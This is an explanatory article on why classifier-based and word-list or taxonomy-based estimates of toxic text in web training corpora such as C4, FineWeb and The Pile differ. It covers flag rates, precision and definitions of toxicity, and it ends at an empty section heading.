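# Toxic text in web training data: why classifier-based and taxonomy-based estimates differ

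## Training corpora, toxic text and the two ways of counting it

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of about 365 million English web pages that Google researchers assembled in 2019 to train language models. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) measured in two ways how many of those pages contain toxic language, a loose label for hateful, insulting, obscene or abusive text. A classifier, which is a model that learns from labelled examples to score a text, marked 5.75% of the pages as toxic, or about 21 million. A word list marked 0.01%, or a few tens of thousands.

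C4 is a pretraining corpus, a large body of text from which a language model first learns, mostly by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Later training teaches the model to follow instructions or do particular tasks, but most of its training text comes from the pretraining corpus, and most of that usually comes from the web.

A corpus is made up of documents. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) defines a document in C4 as the text scraped from a single web address. In other corpora, a document can be an image caption, a scientific paper or a file of computer code. Documents in C4 range from 5 to about 102,000 tokens, while the longest document in The Pile, a mixed corpus of web text, books and code, is an encyclopedia of 28 million tokens. A percentage of documents gives a caption the same weight as that encyclopedia.

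### From web pages to a corpus

Most public corpora are built from Common Crawl, an archive of web snapshots that has been growing since 2007. According to Common Crawl, its October 2026 snapshot holds 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes of uncompressed content. Corpus builders cut this material down in similar steps, though the order and details differ between projects.

The first step in building a corpus is to extract the readable text from web pages, which are mostly markup and scripts. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 84.78 tebibytes of compressed page files and 5.84 tebibytes of compressed text extracted from them. When Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) built C4 for *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, they found that most of Common Crawl's extracted text was gibberish, menus, error messages and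 duplicates. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, ran their own extractor on the raw pages because Common Crawl's extracted text kept too many menus. Small models that they trained on the cleaner text did better on standard tests. Their corpus, FineWeb, contains 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots.

Next, a program guesses the language of each page and scores how strongly the page looks like English. The builder then chooses a cut-off, the score a page must reach to count as English. Raffel and colleagues set theirs at 0.99, while Penedo and colleagues, who used a different program, set theirs at 0.65. Toxicity classifiers also produce scores, with cut-offs that people choose.

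Quality filters then remove text that does not look like prose. For C4, Raffel and colleagues kept only lines that ended in a full stop, an exclamation mark, a question mark or a closing quotation mark. They also removed pages with fewer than five sentences and pages with a curly bracket, which usually indicates computer code. Penedo and colleagues tested these rules for FineWeb and dropped the punctuation rule, which by itself would have removed around 30% of their tokens. Dataset builders also delete duplicates, which are common on the web. FineWeb's builders treated pages as duplicates if they were at least 75% similar and came from the same snapshot.

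Some corpus builders add a filter for offensive material. Raffel and colleagues used a blocklist, deleting every page that contained any word on a public list of "bad words". Penedo and colleagues instead blocked adult sites by web address, and they do not include the bad-words rule among the C4 rules they report adopting.

Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 at several stages, showing how much it shrank. The snapshot held 1.1 billion documents identified as English. The filters other than the blocklist reduced that to 395 million, and the blocklist reduced it further to 365 million. Newer projects start with far more documents. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes a pipeline that began with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents. Filtering for quality and language left 38.8 billion, and deduplication left 9.7 billion.

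A toxicity percentage describes a corpus at one stage of one pipeline. A filter that removes toxic pages lowers the percentage, but so can a filter unrelated to toxicity, if the pages it deletes are more toxic than average. Deleting many harmless duplicates raises the percentage, even though it adds no toxic pages.

Web corpora are too large for people to read in full. At one document a minute, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 3,000 years to read C4 and about 80,000 years to read the web documents left in the Olmo 3 pool. Several studies rely on people reading samples of a few hundred pages, but counting toxic text across a whole corpus requires a program.

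### Matching words and scoring text

The simpler program checks text against a fixed word list. Suppose the list contains "damn", "idiot" and "stupid". The program flags "The damn printer is out of paper again" because it contains "damn", although the sentence insults nobody. "People like you should be kept away from keyboards" is an insult, but it passes because it contains none of the three words. The program does not analyse meaning, and anyone with the list can see exactly why it flagged a page.

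A classifier is trained on examples that people have labelled toxic or harmless. It learns which words and combinations of words tend to go with each label, and can then score text it has never seen. For example, it might score the keyboard sentence 0.7 and the printer sentence 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 (the scores, like the sentences, are made up). With a cut-off of 0.5, only the keyboard sentence counts as toxic. With the same classifier and sentences, both would count as harmless at a cut-off of 0.8 and as toxic at 0.3.

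Elazar and colleagues used both a word list and a classifier. The word list, ToxTrig, sorts terms into three categories by whether they mention a minority identity and whether they may be offensive. The classifier was trained on about 200,000 examples from Wikipedia and Twitter.

The share of text counted as toxic can depend heavily on the classifier's cut-off. *The German Commons* (2025) documents a corpus of openly licensed German text. A classifier graded each paragraph from 0 to 7 in five categories, such as religion and violence, and grades up to 3 count as non-toxic. No paragraph scored above 3, so the share of toxic paragraphs is zero. On average, about 95% of paragraphs scored 0, and the rest scored between 1 and 3. Counting every grade above 0 as toxic would therefore have given a share of roughly 5%, though the cut-off the builders chose may well be the sensible one.

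### Two meanings of "taxonomy"

Papers in this field often describe an estimate as "taxonomy-based", a term that covers two quite different procedures. Elazar and colleagues use it for a word list whose terms are sorted into categories. The categories help describe the matches, but the method still counts toxic text by matching words.

A harm taxonomy is a set of defined categories of harmful content that a person or a model applies after reading the whole text. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) defines five kinds of harm (hate and violence, ideological harm such as disinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm). Within each kind, a page can be safe, topical or toxic. Topical pages discuss a harmful subject without promoting it. For example, a clinical guide to eating disorders is topical, while a page that encourages anorexia is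 toxic. The team had GPT-4 Omni, a general-purpose language model, label three million pages using these definitions. A model used this way is an LLM labeler. It labeled 4.1% of Common Crawl pages, 3.9% of FineWeb pages and 2.1% of C4 pages as toxic.

C4 has two taxonomy-based figures, 0.01% and 2.1%, and the second is about two hundred times the first. They don't contradict each other, because the two papers use "taxonomy" in different senses. The comparison between 5.75% and 0.01% uses the first sense, in which the 0.01% comes from a categorised word list and the 5.75% from a classifier.

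### What the percentages measure

All of these numbers are flag rates. A flag rate is the share of documents that an instrument marks as toxic, rightly or wrongly. Most readers want the prevalence, the true share of documents that are toxic under a stated definition. To estimate prevalence from a flag rate, people must read and judge some of the documents to find out how often the instrument is wrong.

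In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000 documents, careful human readers find 40 toxic ones. A program that uses either a word list or a classifier flags 60 of the same 1,000.

| | Toxic | Not toxic | All documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| All documents | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 documents, 40 are toxic, so the prevalence is 4%. The program flags 60, so the flag rate is 6%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are toxic, here 30 of 60, or 50%. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of toxic documents that the program flags, here 30 of 40, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that the program flags, here 30 of 960, or about 3%.

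Half the flags are wrong even though the false-positive rate is only 3%, because harmless documents are so numerous that a small error rate among them produces as many flags as all the toxic documents the program catches. The share of wrong flags rises as a corpus gets cleaner. If only 4 of the 1,000 documents were toxic, the program, with the same recall and false-positive rate, would catch 3 of them and wrongly flag about 31 others. Prevalence would fall tenfold, from 4% to 0.4%, but the flag rate would fall only from 6% to about 3.4%, and more than nine in ten flags would be wrong.

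Errors can also cancel out. A program that missed 10 of the 40 toxic documents and wrongly flagged 10 harmless ones would still produce the correct estimate of 4%, even though a quarter of the documents it flagged were harmless. A plausible percentage is therefore weak evidence that the program has found the right documents, which matters if the next step is to delete them.

Researchers have measured precision and recall on real pages for a few instruments. Mendu and colleagues had two experts label 491 web pages and checked their LLM labeler against them, finding a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79. On the same pages, the Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, had a precision of 0.80 but a recall of only 0.51, so it missed about half of the toxic pages. These figures do not apply directly to a whole corpus, because the pages were picked to cover every kind of harm. As many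 as a third of them were toxic, compared with about 4% of Common Crawl by the LLM labeler's count. Recall might be similar on ordinary web pages, but precision would probably be lower because fewer of them are toxic.

### Who uses the figures

Developers can use toxicity estimates to choose a training corpus. Elazar and colleagues built their tools because developers had no practical way to describe how datasets differ before picking one. A developer who wants a cleaner corpus may well compare toxicity percentages, but the comparison is fair only if the same instrument, with the same cut-off, produced all of them. Even then, the ranking can depend on the instrument. Of the ten corpora in their study, OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, is the most toxic according to the classifier, but the word list ranks peS2o, which consists of scientific papers, highest.

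*Apertus* (2025) describes how the developers of the Apertus language model trained a separate toxicity classifier for each language and removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores. They chose how much text to remove and set the cut-off score to match, so the filter would remove 5% whether the text in a language was very clean or very toxic. The 5% therefore does not measure how toxic the corpus is.

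The figures also go into documentation, the published description of a dataset or of a model trained on it. Dodge and colleagues argue that without such a description, people who use a pretrained model don't know what shaped it. They want builders to describe what their filters removed as well as what the filters kept. *The German Commons*, for example, offers its zero as evidence that a corpus contains very little harmful text.

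Researchers also search corpora for toxic terms after they have been built. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes searching the German, French, Italian and Swiss German parts of FineWeb-2, a multilingual relative of FineWeb, for the slurs and curse words in a dictionary called Weaponized Words. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes similar searches with that dictionary and with the "bad words" list from C4. It gives the number of times each term occurs, but not the share of documents containing it, because what a model memorises seems to depend on how often something appears in its training data. A page that repeats a slur fifty times adds fifty to such a count but only one to a count of toxic documents, so the two kinds of figure cannot be compared directly.

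## Ten corpora counted both ways

Elazar and colleagues ran their word list and their classifier on ten English corpora and reported each result as a share of documents. The corpora range from 8 million documents (OpenWebText) to 3.9 billion (mC4-en). Together they hold about 8.8 billion documents.

### How a document came to count as toxic

Two of the word list's three categories hold possibly offensive terms, one for minorities and one for everything else, and a single match in either flags a document. The third holds harmless terms for minorities, and matches with those are counted separately and don't flag a document. C4 contains 146 million matches with harmless terms and about 158,000 with possibly offensive ones, so a program that treated every term as a sign of toxicity would have flagged far more than 0.01% of C4.

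A program splits the document into sentences, and the classifier marks each one as toxic or harmless. The whole document counts as toxic if any sentence is marked toxic, so a scientific paper with 299 harmless sentences and one flagged sentence counts the same as a page where every sentence is abusive.

Docs.rs' *wimbd 0.3.0* identifies the package the team released as the code that accompanies the paper. The toxicity script, which the code-browsing site Rust Digger displays, follows these rules but also skips every document longer than 99,999 characters, whichever method is running. If the team used this version for the published figures, neither method scored the 28-million-token encyclopedia in The Pile. OpenWebText's builders had cut their longest texts into pieces of exactly 100,000 characters, one more than the limit, so the script skips those pieces too. A missing letter in the code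 also nearly disables the last term in each of the three categories, which probably changes little unless one of those terms is common.

### The ten results

In the table, the ratio is the classifier's share of documents divided by the word list's. The last three columns count individual matches with the word list, in thousands (K), millions (M) or billions (B).

| Corpus | Classifier | Word list | Ratio | Offensive terms for minorities | Other offensive terms | Harmless terms for minorities |
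|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 16.47% | 13.8% | 1.2 | 149K | 3.55M | 13.5M |
| C4 | 5.75% | 0.01% | 575 | 158K | 47 | 146M |
| mC4-en | 6.09% | 0.15% | 41 | 31.4M | 6.55M | 2.85B |
| OSCAR | 9.58% | 8.97% | 1.1 | 8.91M | 236M | 549M |
| The Pile | 8.27% | 7.67% | 1.1 | 4.55M | 84.7M | 238M |
| RedPajama | 10.3% | 7.88% | 1.3 | 15.2M | 283M | 1.43B |
| S2ORC | 10.52% | 16.55% | 0.6 | 95.9K | 8.02M | 33M |
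| peS2o | 9.56% | 17.0% | 0.6 | 47.8K | 5.96M | 26.7M |
| LAION-2B-en | 1.09% | 0.89% | 1.2 | 2.69M | 25.4M | 182M |
| The Stack | 1.16% | 1.85% | 0.6 | 4.63M | 84.8M | 228M |

For five of the corpora, the classifier and the taxonomy give similar shares of toxic text, with the classifier's slightly higher. These are OpenWebText (web pages that Reddit users linked to), OSCAR (pages from Common Crawl), The Pile, RedPajama (a public imitation of the training data for Meta's LLaMA models) and LAION-2B-en (image captions).

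The gap is very large only for C4 and mC4-en, an English web corpus that Google researchers built later on a similar plan. The builders of both had already used a blocklist to delete pages. Elazar and colleagues name C4 as the only one of the ten with such a filter, but their own description of mC4-en mentions one. *UniMax* (2023), the paper that introduced this version of mC4-en, confirms that it was filtered. It reports that the builders kept a random 0.1% of the documents with bad words, so that models would see every term at least occasionally, and dropped from the blocklist any term that would have removed more than 10% of a language's documents. C4's documents make up only 0.04% of mC4-en, so overlap between the two corpora doesn't explain the second large gap.

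About half of RedPajama's unique documents come from C4, which should lower its word-list share much more than its classifier share, and RedPajama does have the highest ratio of the five. If C4 supplied between 345 and 365 million of RedPajama's 930 million documents, each instrument would flag roughly 13% of the remaining documents. This estimate is rough, but it fits the idea that blocklist filtering creates the gap.

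The ratio of 575 is imprecise because the published word-list share has only one significant digit. Any share from 0.005% to 0.015% rounds to 0.01%, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 380 to 1,150. Ratios also make C4 look more exceptional than it is. The two estimates differ by 5.7 percentage points on C4 and by 7.4 on peS2o, where the ratio is an unremarkable 0.6.

The word list flags more documents than the classifier in three corpora: S2ORC and peS2o, which consist of scientific papers, and The Stack, which consists of computer code. Since peS2o is a cleaned version of S2ORC, this reversal appears in only two kinds of text. Elazar and colleagues call it surprising that peS2o has the highest word-list share, since its papers don't come from the web. That share is 17.0% in the paper's full results but is understated as 16.6% in its summary of findings.

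Scientific papers are long, which helps explain why so many contain at least one match. peS2o has about 136 offensive matches per million tokens, compared with about 477 for OpenWebText. But length does not readily explain the reversal, because a longer document also gives the classifier more sentences to flag. More likely, some of the list's "offensive" terms have ordinary technical meanings.

### Subtle abuse or false alarms

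The classifier flags 21 million documents in C4, and more than 99% of them contain no listed offensive word, even if every document the word list flagged is among them. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the classifier's figure "may indicate subtleties" that C4's blocklist missed, such as insults in polite vocabulary. Alternatively, the classifier may be raising false alarms. Either explanation would produce a high classifier share and a tiny word-list share, so the two percentages aren't enough to tell which is right.

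The team did not report a hand check of the toxicity flags, but they did check their search for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses by hand, examining up to 100 matches of each type in each corpus. The pattern for phone numbers was right 92% of the time on C4 but only 9% on The Stack, which is full of long numbers that look like phone numbers. A toxicity classifier's precision could vary in the same way, so a figure measured on web pages would be a poor guide to its precision on papers or code.

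Some of the classifier's flags on scientific papers may be false alarms. It flags 9.56% of peS2o, which consists of research papers, and 9.58% of OSCAR, which consists of web pages, but research papers seem unlikely to be as abusive as web pages. Counting a document as toxic when only one sentence is flagged probably inflates the figure for long papers, but the classifier would still be wrong about those sentences. So it can flag several percent of the documents in a corpus that contains little toxicity.

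Mendu and colleagues' LLM labeler marked 2.1% of C4 pages as toxic, while the classifier flagged 5.75%. If the labeler's figure is right and the classifier caught every toxic page, about 37% of the classifier's flags would be correct. This is a rough upper limit on its precision, which would be lower if it missed some of the toxic pages.

The two studies measured different things, which weakens the comparison. Mendu and colleagues count much besides abusive language, and sexual content alone accounts for more than half of the toxic pages they found in Common Crawl. A profanity detector might correctly flag a page of coarse but good-natured banter that would be a false alarm under their scheme. Even so, both explanations seem to hold in part. C4 contains toxic pages that a word list misses, since 2.1% is far above 0.01%, but they probably make up a minority of what the classifier flagged.

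The more recent *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) carried out something close to the missing check, on a different classifier. That safety classifier gave 4.7% of documents a score of 3 or more, which the team treats as harmful. The team then had Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, rescore samples of the flagged documents. The model lowered 85% of the 3s, which removed them from the harmful group. It also lowered 98% of the 4s, and only about 3% of the 5s kept their score. A harmful share near 5% can therefore consist largely of documents that a more careful check would clear. The team rechecked only flagged documents, so the results don't show how many harmful documents the classifier missed.

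To settle whether the paper's explanation holds for C4, several people could each judge the same 400 documents, drawn at random from the 21 million that the classifier flagged, under a single written definition. That sample would give the classifier's precision to within about five percentage points. If readers judged 80% of the documents toxic, the correct flags alone would amount to 4.6% of C4, and the explanation would hold. If they judged 10% toxic, the correct flags would amount to less than 0.6%.

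Readers would also need a sample of the documents that the classifier did not flag. These make up 94% of C4, so if 1 in 100 of them were toxic, they would add 0.9 percentage points to the true share of toxic documents.

A second test would show how much of the ratio is due to the blocklist. Dodge and colleagues host a version of C4 that went through every filter except the blocklist, and anyone could run the classifier and the word list on it. The blocklist deleted 30 million of 395 million documents, or 7.6%, which is very close to the word-list share in The Pile. If the word list flagged all of those documents, its share would rise from 0.01% to about 7.6%. The ratio would then fall from 575 to between 0.7 and 1.7, depending on how many of the restored documents the classifier flagged. This test would not show whether the classifier's flags are correct.

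### Similar totals, different documents

The two methods can flag the same number of documents without flagging the same ones. Elazar and colleagues don't report how many documents both methods flagged, and their released script can't be used to calculate it because it runs one method at a time and prints only totals. On OSCAR, the methods flag 9.58% and 8.97% of documents, and the two sets could overlap almost completely or not at all. Together they flag between 9.58% and 18.55% of the corpus, so a developer who deleted every document flagged by either method could lose about twice as many as either percentage suggests.

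An earlier study, *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021), gives a reason to expect only partial overlap. Luccioni and Viviano ran several detectors on the same 5.8 million pages from Common Crawl. The pages came from a random 1% of the files in the November and December 2020 snapshot, filtered by language.

They used three methods to detect hate speech. HateSonar is an older type of statistical classifier, trained on posts from Twitter and web forums. DELIMIT is a neural network trained on social media posts. The third method matched pages against a list of hateful words and phrases from the Hatebase database. For sexual content, they used only a list of terms taken from adult websites, because they found no suitable classifier to compare it with.

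| Method | Share of pages flagged |
|---|---|
| HateSonar | 4.02% |
| DELIMIT | 5.24% |
| Hate terms, at least 1 match | 17.78% |
| Hate terms, at least 3 matches | 6.38% |
| Hate terms, at least 10 matches | 1.16% |
| Sexual terms, at least 1 match | 2.36% |
| Sexual terms, at least 3 matches | 1.36% |
| Sexual terms, at least 10 matches | 0.73% |

Luccioni and Viviano conclude that the three hate-speech methods give similar estimates, between 4% and 6.4%. But that agreement depends on their decision to require three matches from the list, which they made because word matching has a high false-positive rate. The threshold also determines which method flags more pages in the same sample. If they had accepted a single match, as Elazar and colleagues did two years later, the list would have flagged more than three times as many pages as DELIMIT, but if they had required ten, DELIMIT would have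 flagged more than four times as many as the list.

The similar totals also covered different kinds of pages. In the samples Luccioni and Viviano read, the list picked up racial slurs, while HateSonar also flagged debates about racial supremacy and racially charged conspiracy theories. Many of the pages DELIMIT flagged were pornography that described violence against particular ethnic groups. Each method found different clear cases of hate speech. The list agreed more with HateSonar than with DELIMIT, perhaps because the list and HateSonar both rely on counting words. The study reports correlations between the methods but not how many pages two or more of them flagged.

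They also tested a common quality filter, which scores a page by how predictable its text is to a language model trained on good writing such as Wikipedia. They split the pages into thirds by this score. At least one sexual term appeared on 1.81% of pages in the best third and 3.97% in the worst. The share of pages DELIMIT flagged hardly changed, at 5.77% in the best third and 5.66% in the worst. Filtering for quality may therefore remove a lot of pornography but almost no hate speech, so whether a toxicity percentage falls can depend on which of the two the instrument measures.

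### A second classifier on OpenWebText

OpenWebText has the highest classifier share of any corpus in the 2023 study. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) had already scored its roughly 8 million documents with the Perspective API in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They also scored WebText, the private corpus that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 and that OpenWebText imitates. Perspective gives each document a score that can be read as a probability of toxicity, and they counted a document as toxic if it scored 0.5 or above. By this measure, 2.1% of OpenWebText and 4.3% of WebText were toxic.

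Elazar and colleagues report that 16.47% of OpenWebText documents are toxic according to their classifier and 13.8% according to their word list. Their classifier's share is nearly eight times Perspective's (about 1.3 million documents against 170,000), but only 1.2 times the word list's. The estimate for this corpus therefore depends far more on which of the two classifiers is used than on whether a classifier or a word list is used.

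Several differences between the studies contribute to the eightfold difference. Gehman and colleagues scored each document as a whole, while Elazar and colleagues flagged a document if any one sentence was classified as toxic. The classifiers were trained on different examples, and a cut-off of 0.5 may not be equally strict for both. The published figures don't show how much each of these contributes.

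Perspective also scores text for more specific qualities, and Gehman and colleagues published shares for those as well, all at the same cut-off.

| Perspective label | OpenWebText | WebText |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Severe toxicity | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| Profanity | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| Sexual | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| Insult | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| Identity attack | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Threat | 5.5% | 4.2% |
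| Flirtation | 7.9% | 4.3% |

On OpenWebText, the shares run from 1.4% to 7.9%, so a researcher using the same classifier, cut-off and corpus could report a figure more than five times as high by choosing a different label. The highest share is for flirtation, which includes compliments about someone's looks, and even that is less than half of 16.47%. On WebText, all eight shares lie between 4.1% and 5.0%, a narrow range for qualities as different as threats and flirtation. Perhaps a single group of documents scores high on every label.

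WebText's higher toxicity is unexpected, since Gehman and colleagues note that OpenAI had used a blocklist of offensive Reddit communities and "bad" words. The comparison shows that filtering a corpus this way doesn't guarantee a low classifier score, but it can't measure the blocklist's effect because the two corpora overlap by only about 29% and cover different periods.

Three members of Gehman's team compared Perspective with their own judgement on 100 OpenWebText documents, and agreed with it 88% of the time. This figure doesn't measure Perspective's precision. In a random sample of OpenWebText, a program that called every document harmless would agree with Perspective about 98% of the time.

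The documents' sources provide better support for Perspective's scores. At least 212,000 documents, or 3% of OpenWebText, came from links posted in Reddit communities that the site had banned or quarantined, and these documents scored substantially higher than the rest. News sites with poor ratings for factual reliability also had a larger share of toxic documents. Perspective scored the text without using either the Reddit bans and quarantines or the reliability ratings, so its scores evidently reflect real differences between the documents.

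### Counts since 2023

The three studies date from 2020 to 2023, and their corpora and classifiers are now old. More recent projects have tended to change the measurement method rather than count both ways. Mendu and colleagues, for instance, used their LLM labeler. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* reports only word searches, and extends them from slurs and obscenities to the names of chemical weapons.

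The most similar work is *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which proposes a standard safety report for every new pretraining dataset. The report shows how a classifier's safety scores are distributed over a sample of the corpus and gives the frequency of harmful phrases in 14 categories. The scores describe pieces of text, while the phrase counts are per million tokens, so dividing one by the other would not produce a ratio like those for the ten corpora of 2023.

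FineWeb would be a good corpus for repeating the comparison. Its builders apparently did not use the bad-words rule, so if the 2023 pattern still holds, a word list and a classifier should flag similar shares of its pages.

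## What counts as toxic

Researchers use "toxic" for at least five things: profanity, offensive language, hate speech, rudeness that drives people out of a discussion, and content that promotes harm. A page can easily meet one of these definitions and none of the others, so a word list and a classifier can both work as intended and still give different percentages for the same corpus. Anyone who repeats the 2023 comparison on FineWeb first needs to decide what each is supposed to find.

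### Five definitions

Profanity means swear words, slurs and other taboo words. It is the easiest of the five to check for because it depends only on which words appear. But checking for these words misses indirect hostility, as *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) points out.

Whether language is offensive depends on its purpose or effect as well as its vocabulary. One definition, which *SMARTER* (2025) reproduces from an existing dataset, covers rude, hurtful, derogatory, obscene or insulting language used to upset or embarrass people. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, object that what counts as "offensive" depends on the audience, since a remark that offends one group of readers may not bother another.

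Hate speech is narrower than toxic text because it must target a group. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, define it as language that expresses hatred towards a group or aims to demean, humiliate or insult its members. Calling a driver an idiot, for example, is offensive but not hate speech.

Davidson and colleagues took a random sample of about 25,000 tweets that contained a term from Hatebase, the database behind Luccioni and Viviano's word list. At least three people sorted each tweet into one of three classes, with instructions to consider the context and not just the words. By majority vote, 5% of the tweets were hate speech, 76% were offensive but not hateful, and about 17% were neither. So 5% of the tweets are toxic if the word means hate speech, and about 81% are toxic if it also covers other offensive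 language.

The fourth definition comes from Perspective API, the classifier that Gehman and colleagues ran on OpenWebText. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave ...". This definition doesn't require a swear word or a targeted group.

The fifth definition depends on what a page promotes. Under Mendu and colleagues' harm scheme, a polite, well-written guide to buying drugs is toxic, but an angry argument about football probably isn't.

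Researchers disagree on how these categories relate. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) treats offensive language as a broad category that includes hate speech, while the Chinese survey treats offensiveness as narrower than toxicity. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) divides toxicity into hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), which deals with cleaning training data, defines toxicity as unethical statements containing offensiveness, hate or bias, but also gives Perspective's wording about rudeness and leaving a conversation in the same paragraph.

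### "And" or "or" in Perspective's definition

Under Perspective's published definition, a toxic comment must be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and also likely to make someone leave. The people who labelled the training comments had different instructions, quoted in *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021). These defined a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion".

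Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out this mismatch in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. The published definition requires both criteria, but the rating scheme let raters apply either one alone. Suppose that, of 100 comments, 12 are rude, 9 are likely to drive someone away, and 5 are both. The published definition covers only those 5, while the rating scheme covers all 16 that meet at least one criterion. Because the classifier learned from the raters' labels, its scores probably reflect the broader meaning.

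There is also reason to doubt that toxicity makes people leave. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which hiding toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, so toxic material can keep some readers engaged. The criterion fits a pretraining corpus even less well, because a shopping page or an encyclopedia article isn't part of a discussion that a reader could leave.

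The raters also marked comments separately for obscenity, sexually explicit content, identity-based attacks, insults and threats. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, presented similar labels as types of toxicity when it released about 160,000 labelled Wikipedia comments for a public competition. But Fortuna and colleagues found 317 comments labelled "obscene" and 301 labelled "insult" that were not labelled "toxic". These numbers are small for such a large dataset, but they mean that adding up the subtypes would not give exactly the same total as counting toxic comments.

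### Five hard cases

The table shows how each definition, read literally, classifies five kinds of page. A program's output may differ.

| Page | Profanity | Offensive language | Hate speech | Perspective's published definition | Harm scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide-prevention page | No | No | No | No | Topical |
| News report quoting a slur | Yes | No | No | No | Topical |
| Friendly use of a reclaimed slur | Yes | Disputed | No | Depends on the reader | Probably safe |
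| Politely worded racist essay | No | Disputed | Yes | Probably | Toxic |
| Pornographic page without insults | Usually | No | No | No | Toxic |

Four of the five pages count as toxic under only one of the two definitions, profanity or hate speech. A corpus of news reports and pornography could have a high rate of profanity and no hate speech, while a corpus of polite racist essays would have a high rate of hate speech and no profanity.

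The suicide-prevention page and the news report are topical under the harm scheme because neither promotes the harm it mentions. A developer may still want to know how many such pages a corpus contains.

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use among themselves as a sign of solidarity or pride. Davidson and colleagues treat such uses as potentially offensive but not hateful. Under the definition in *SMARTER*, they wouldn't be offensive either, because the speaker isn't trying to upset anyone.

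Whether the racist essay counts as offensive language is disputed because, although it is derogatory, its author may not intend to upset the reader. Readers do find such writing offensive, however. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), 641 people in the United States rated 15 short posts. Several of the posts, including one expressing a preference against Black doctors, were anti-Black but contained no vulgar words. White and Black raters both gave these posts an average of more than 3.5 out of 5 for offensiveness.

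Whether the pornographic page counts as toxic depends on the choice between "and" and "or". The page isn't rude to anybody, so it doesn't meet Perspective's published definition. But the same text could well drive people away if someone posted it in a comment section, which would be enough under the raters' instructions. Perspective also scores sexually explicit content separately, so a researcher who uses only the main toxicity score may miss much of that content.

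### Judging a page by topic and intent

Mendu and colleagues apply the same three labels to each of their five kinds of harm. Pages labeled safe have nothing to do with the harm. The table gives slightly shortened versions of their descriptions of the other two labels.

| Harm | Topical | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | Neutral records of extremism, criticism of violent ideologies, education against hate | Promotion of racial or ethnic hatred, endorsement of terrorism, targeted harassment |
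| Ideological harm | Analysis of conspiracy theories, reporting on misinformation, studies of social bias | Health disinformation, political radicalisation, pseudoscientific indoctrination |
| Sexual content | Clinical sexual health, artistic nudity, education about consent | Graphic sexual exploitation, normalising non-consensual acts, commercial content involving minors |
| Illegal activities | Cybersecurity advice, debate about drug policy, ethical hacking tutorials | Guides to financial fraud, promotion of darknet markets, methods for exposing private information |
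| Self-inflicted harm | Recovery programmes, clinical guidelines on eating disorders, addiction treatment | Romanticising suicide methods, pro-anorexia communities, instructions for substance abuse |

In practice, the category of toxic sexual content includes ordinary pornography, which its written description might seem to exclude by mentioning exploitation and lack of consent. The researchers give a pornography site as their example and report that explicit pornography dominates the sexual content in Common Crawl.

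The next table breaks down the labels that their GPT-4 Omni prompt gave to a million pages from each corpus, as percentages of pages.

| | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Toxic: ideological harm | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Toxic: sexual content | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
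| Toxic: any harm | 4.1 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Topical: any harm | 3.4 | 6.8 | 10.6 |
| Toxic plus topical | 7.5 | 8.9 | 14.5 |

The toxic rows for the five harms add up to slightly more than the toxic total because a page can be toxic under more than one harm. The last row is an upper limit because a page may be toxic under one harm and topical under another.

If only toxic pages count, Common Crawl has the largest share of the three datasets and C4 the smallest. If topical pages count too, FineWeb has the largest share and Common Crawl probably the smallest. Mendu and colleagues attribute the high topical shares in C4 and FineWeb to their having more news, health and legal pages than Common Crawl, which has more shopping sites. Filters that favour well-written prose seem to keep many pages that discuss difficult subjects responsibly.

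A tool that detects harmful subjects but not intent would therefore rate FineWeb as nearly twice as bad as the raw web. In C4, it would flag about three topical pages for every toxic one.

The ranking of the corpora also depends on which harms are counted. Common Crawl and FineWeb have almost the same toxic share, but Common Crawl's largest toxic category is sexual content, while FineWeb's is self-inflicted harm. Extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts account for 91% of toxic pages in the self-inflicted harm category across the three corpora. For hate and violence alone, Common Crawl has the lowest figure of the three, although the difference is only about a tenth of a percentage point.

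### How well the labels match expert judgement

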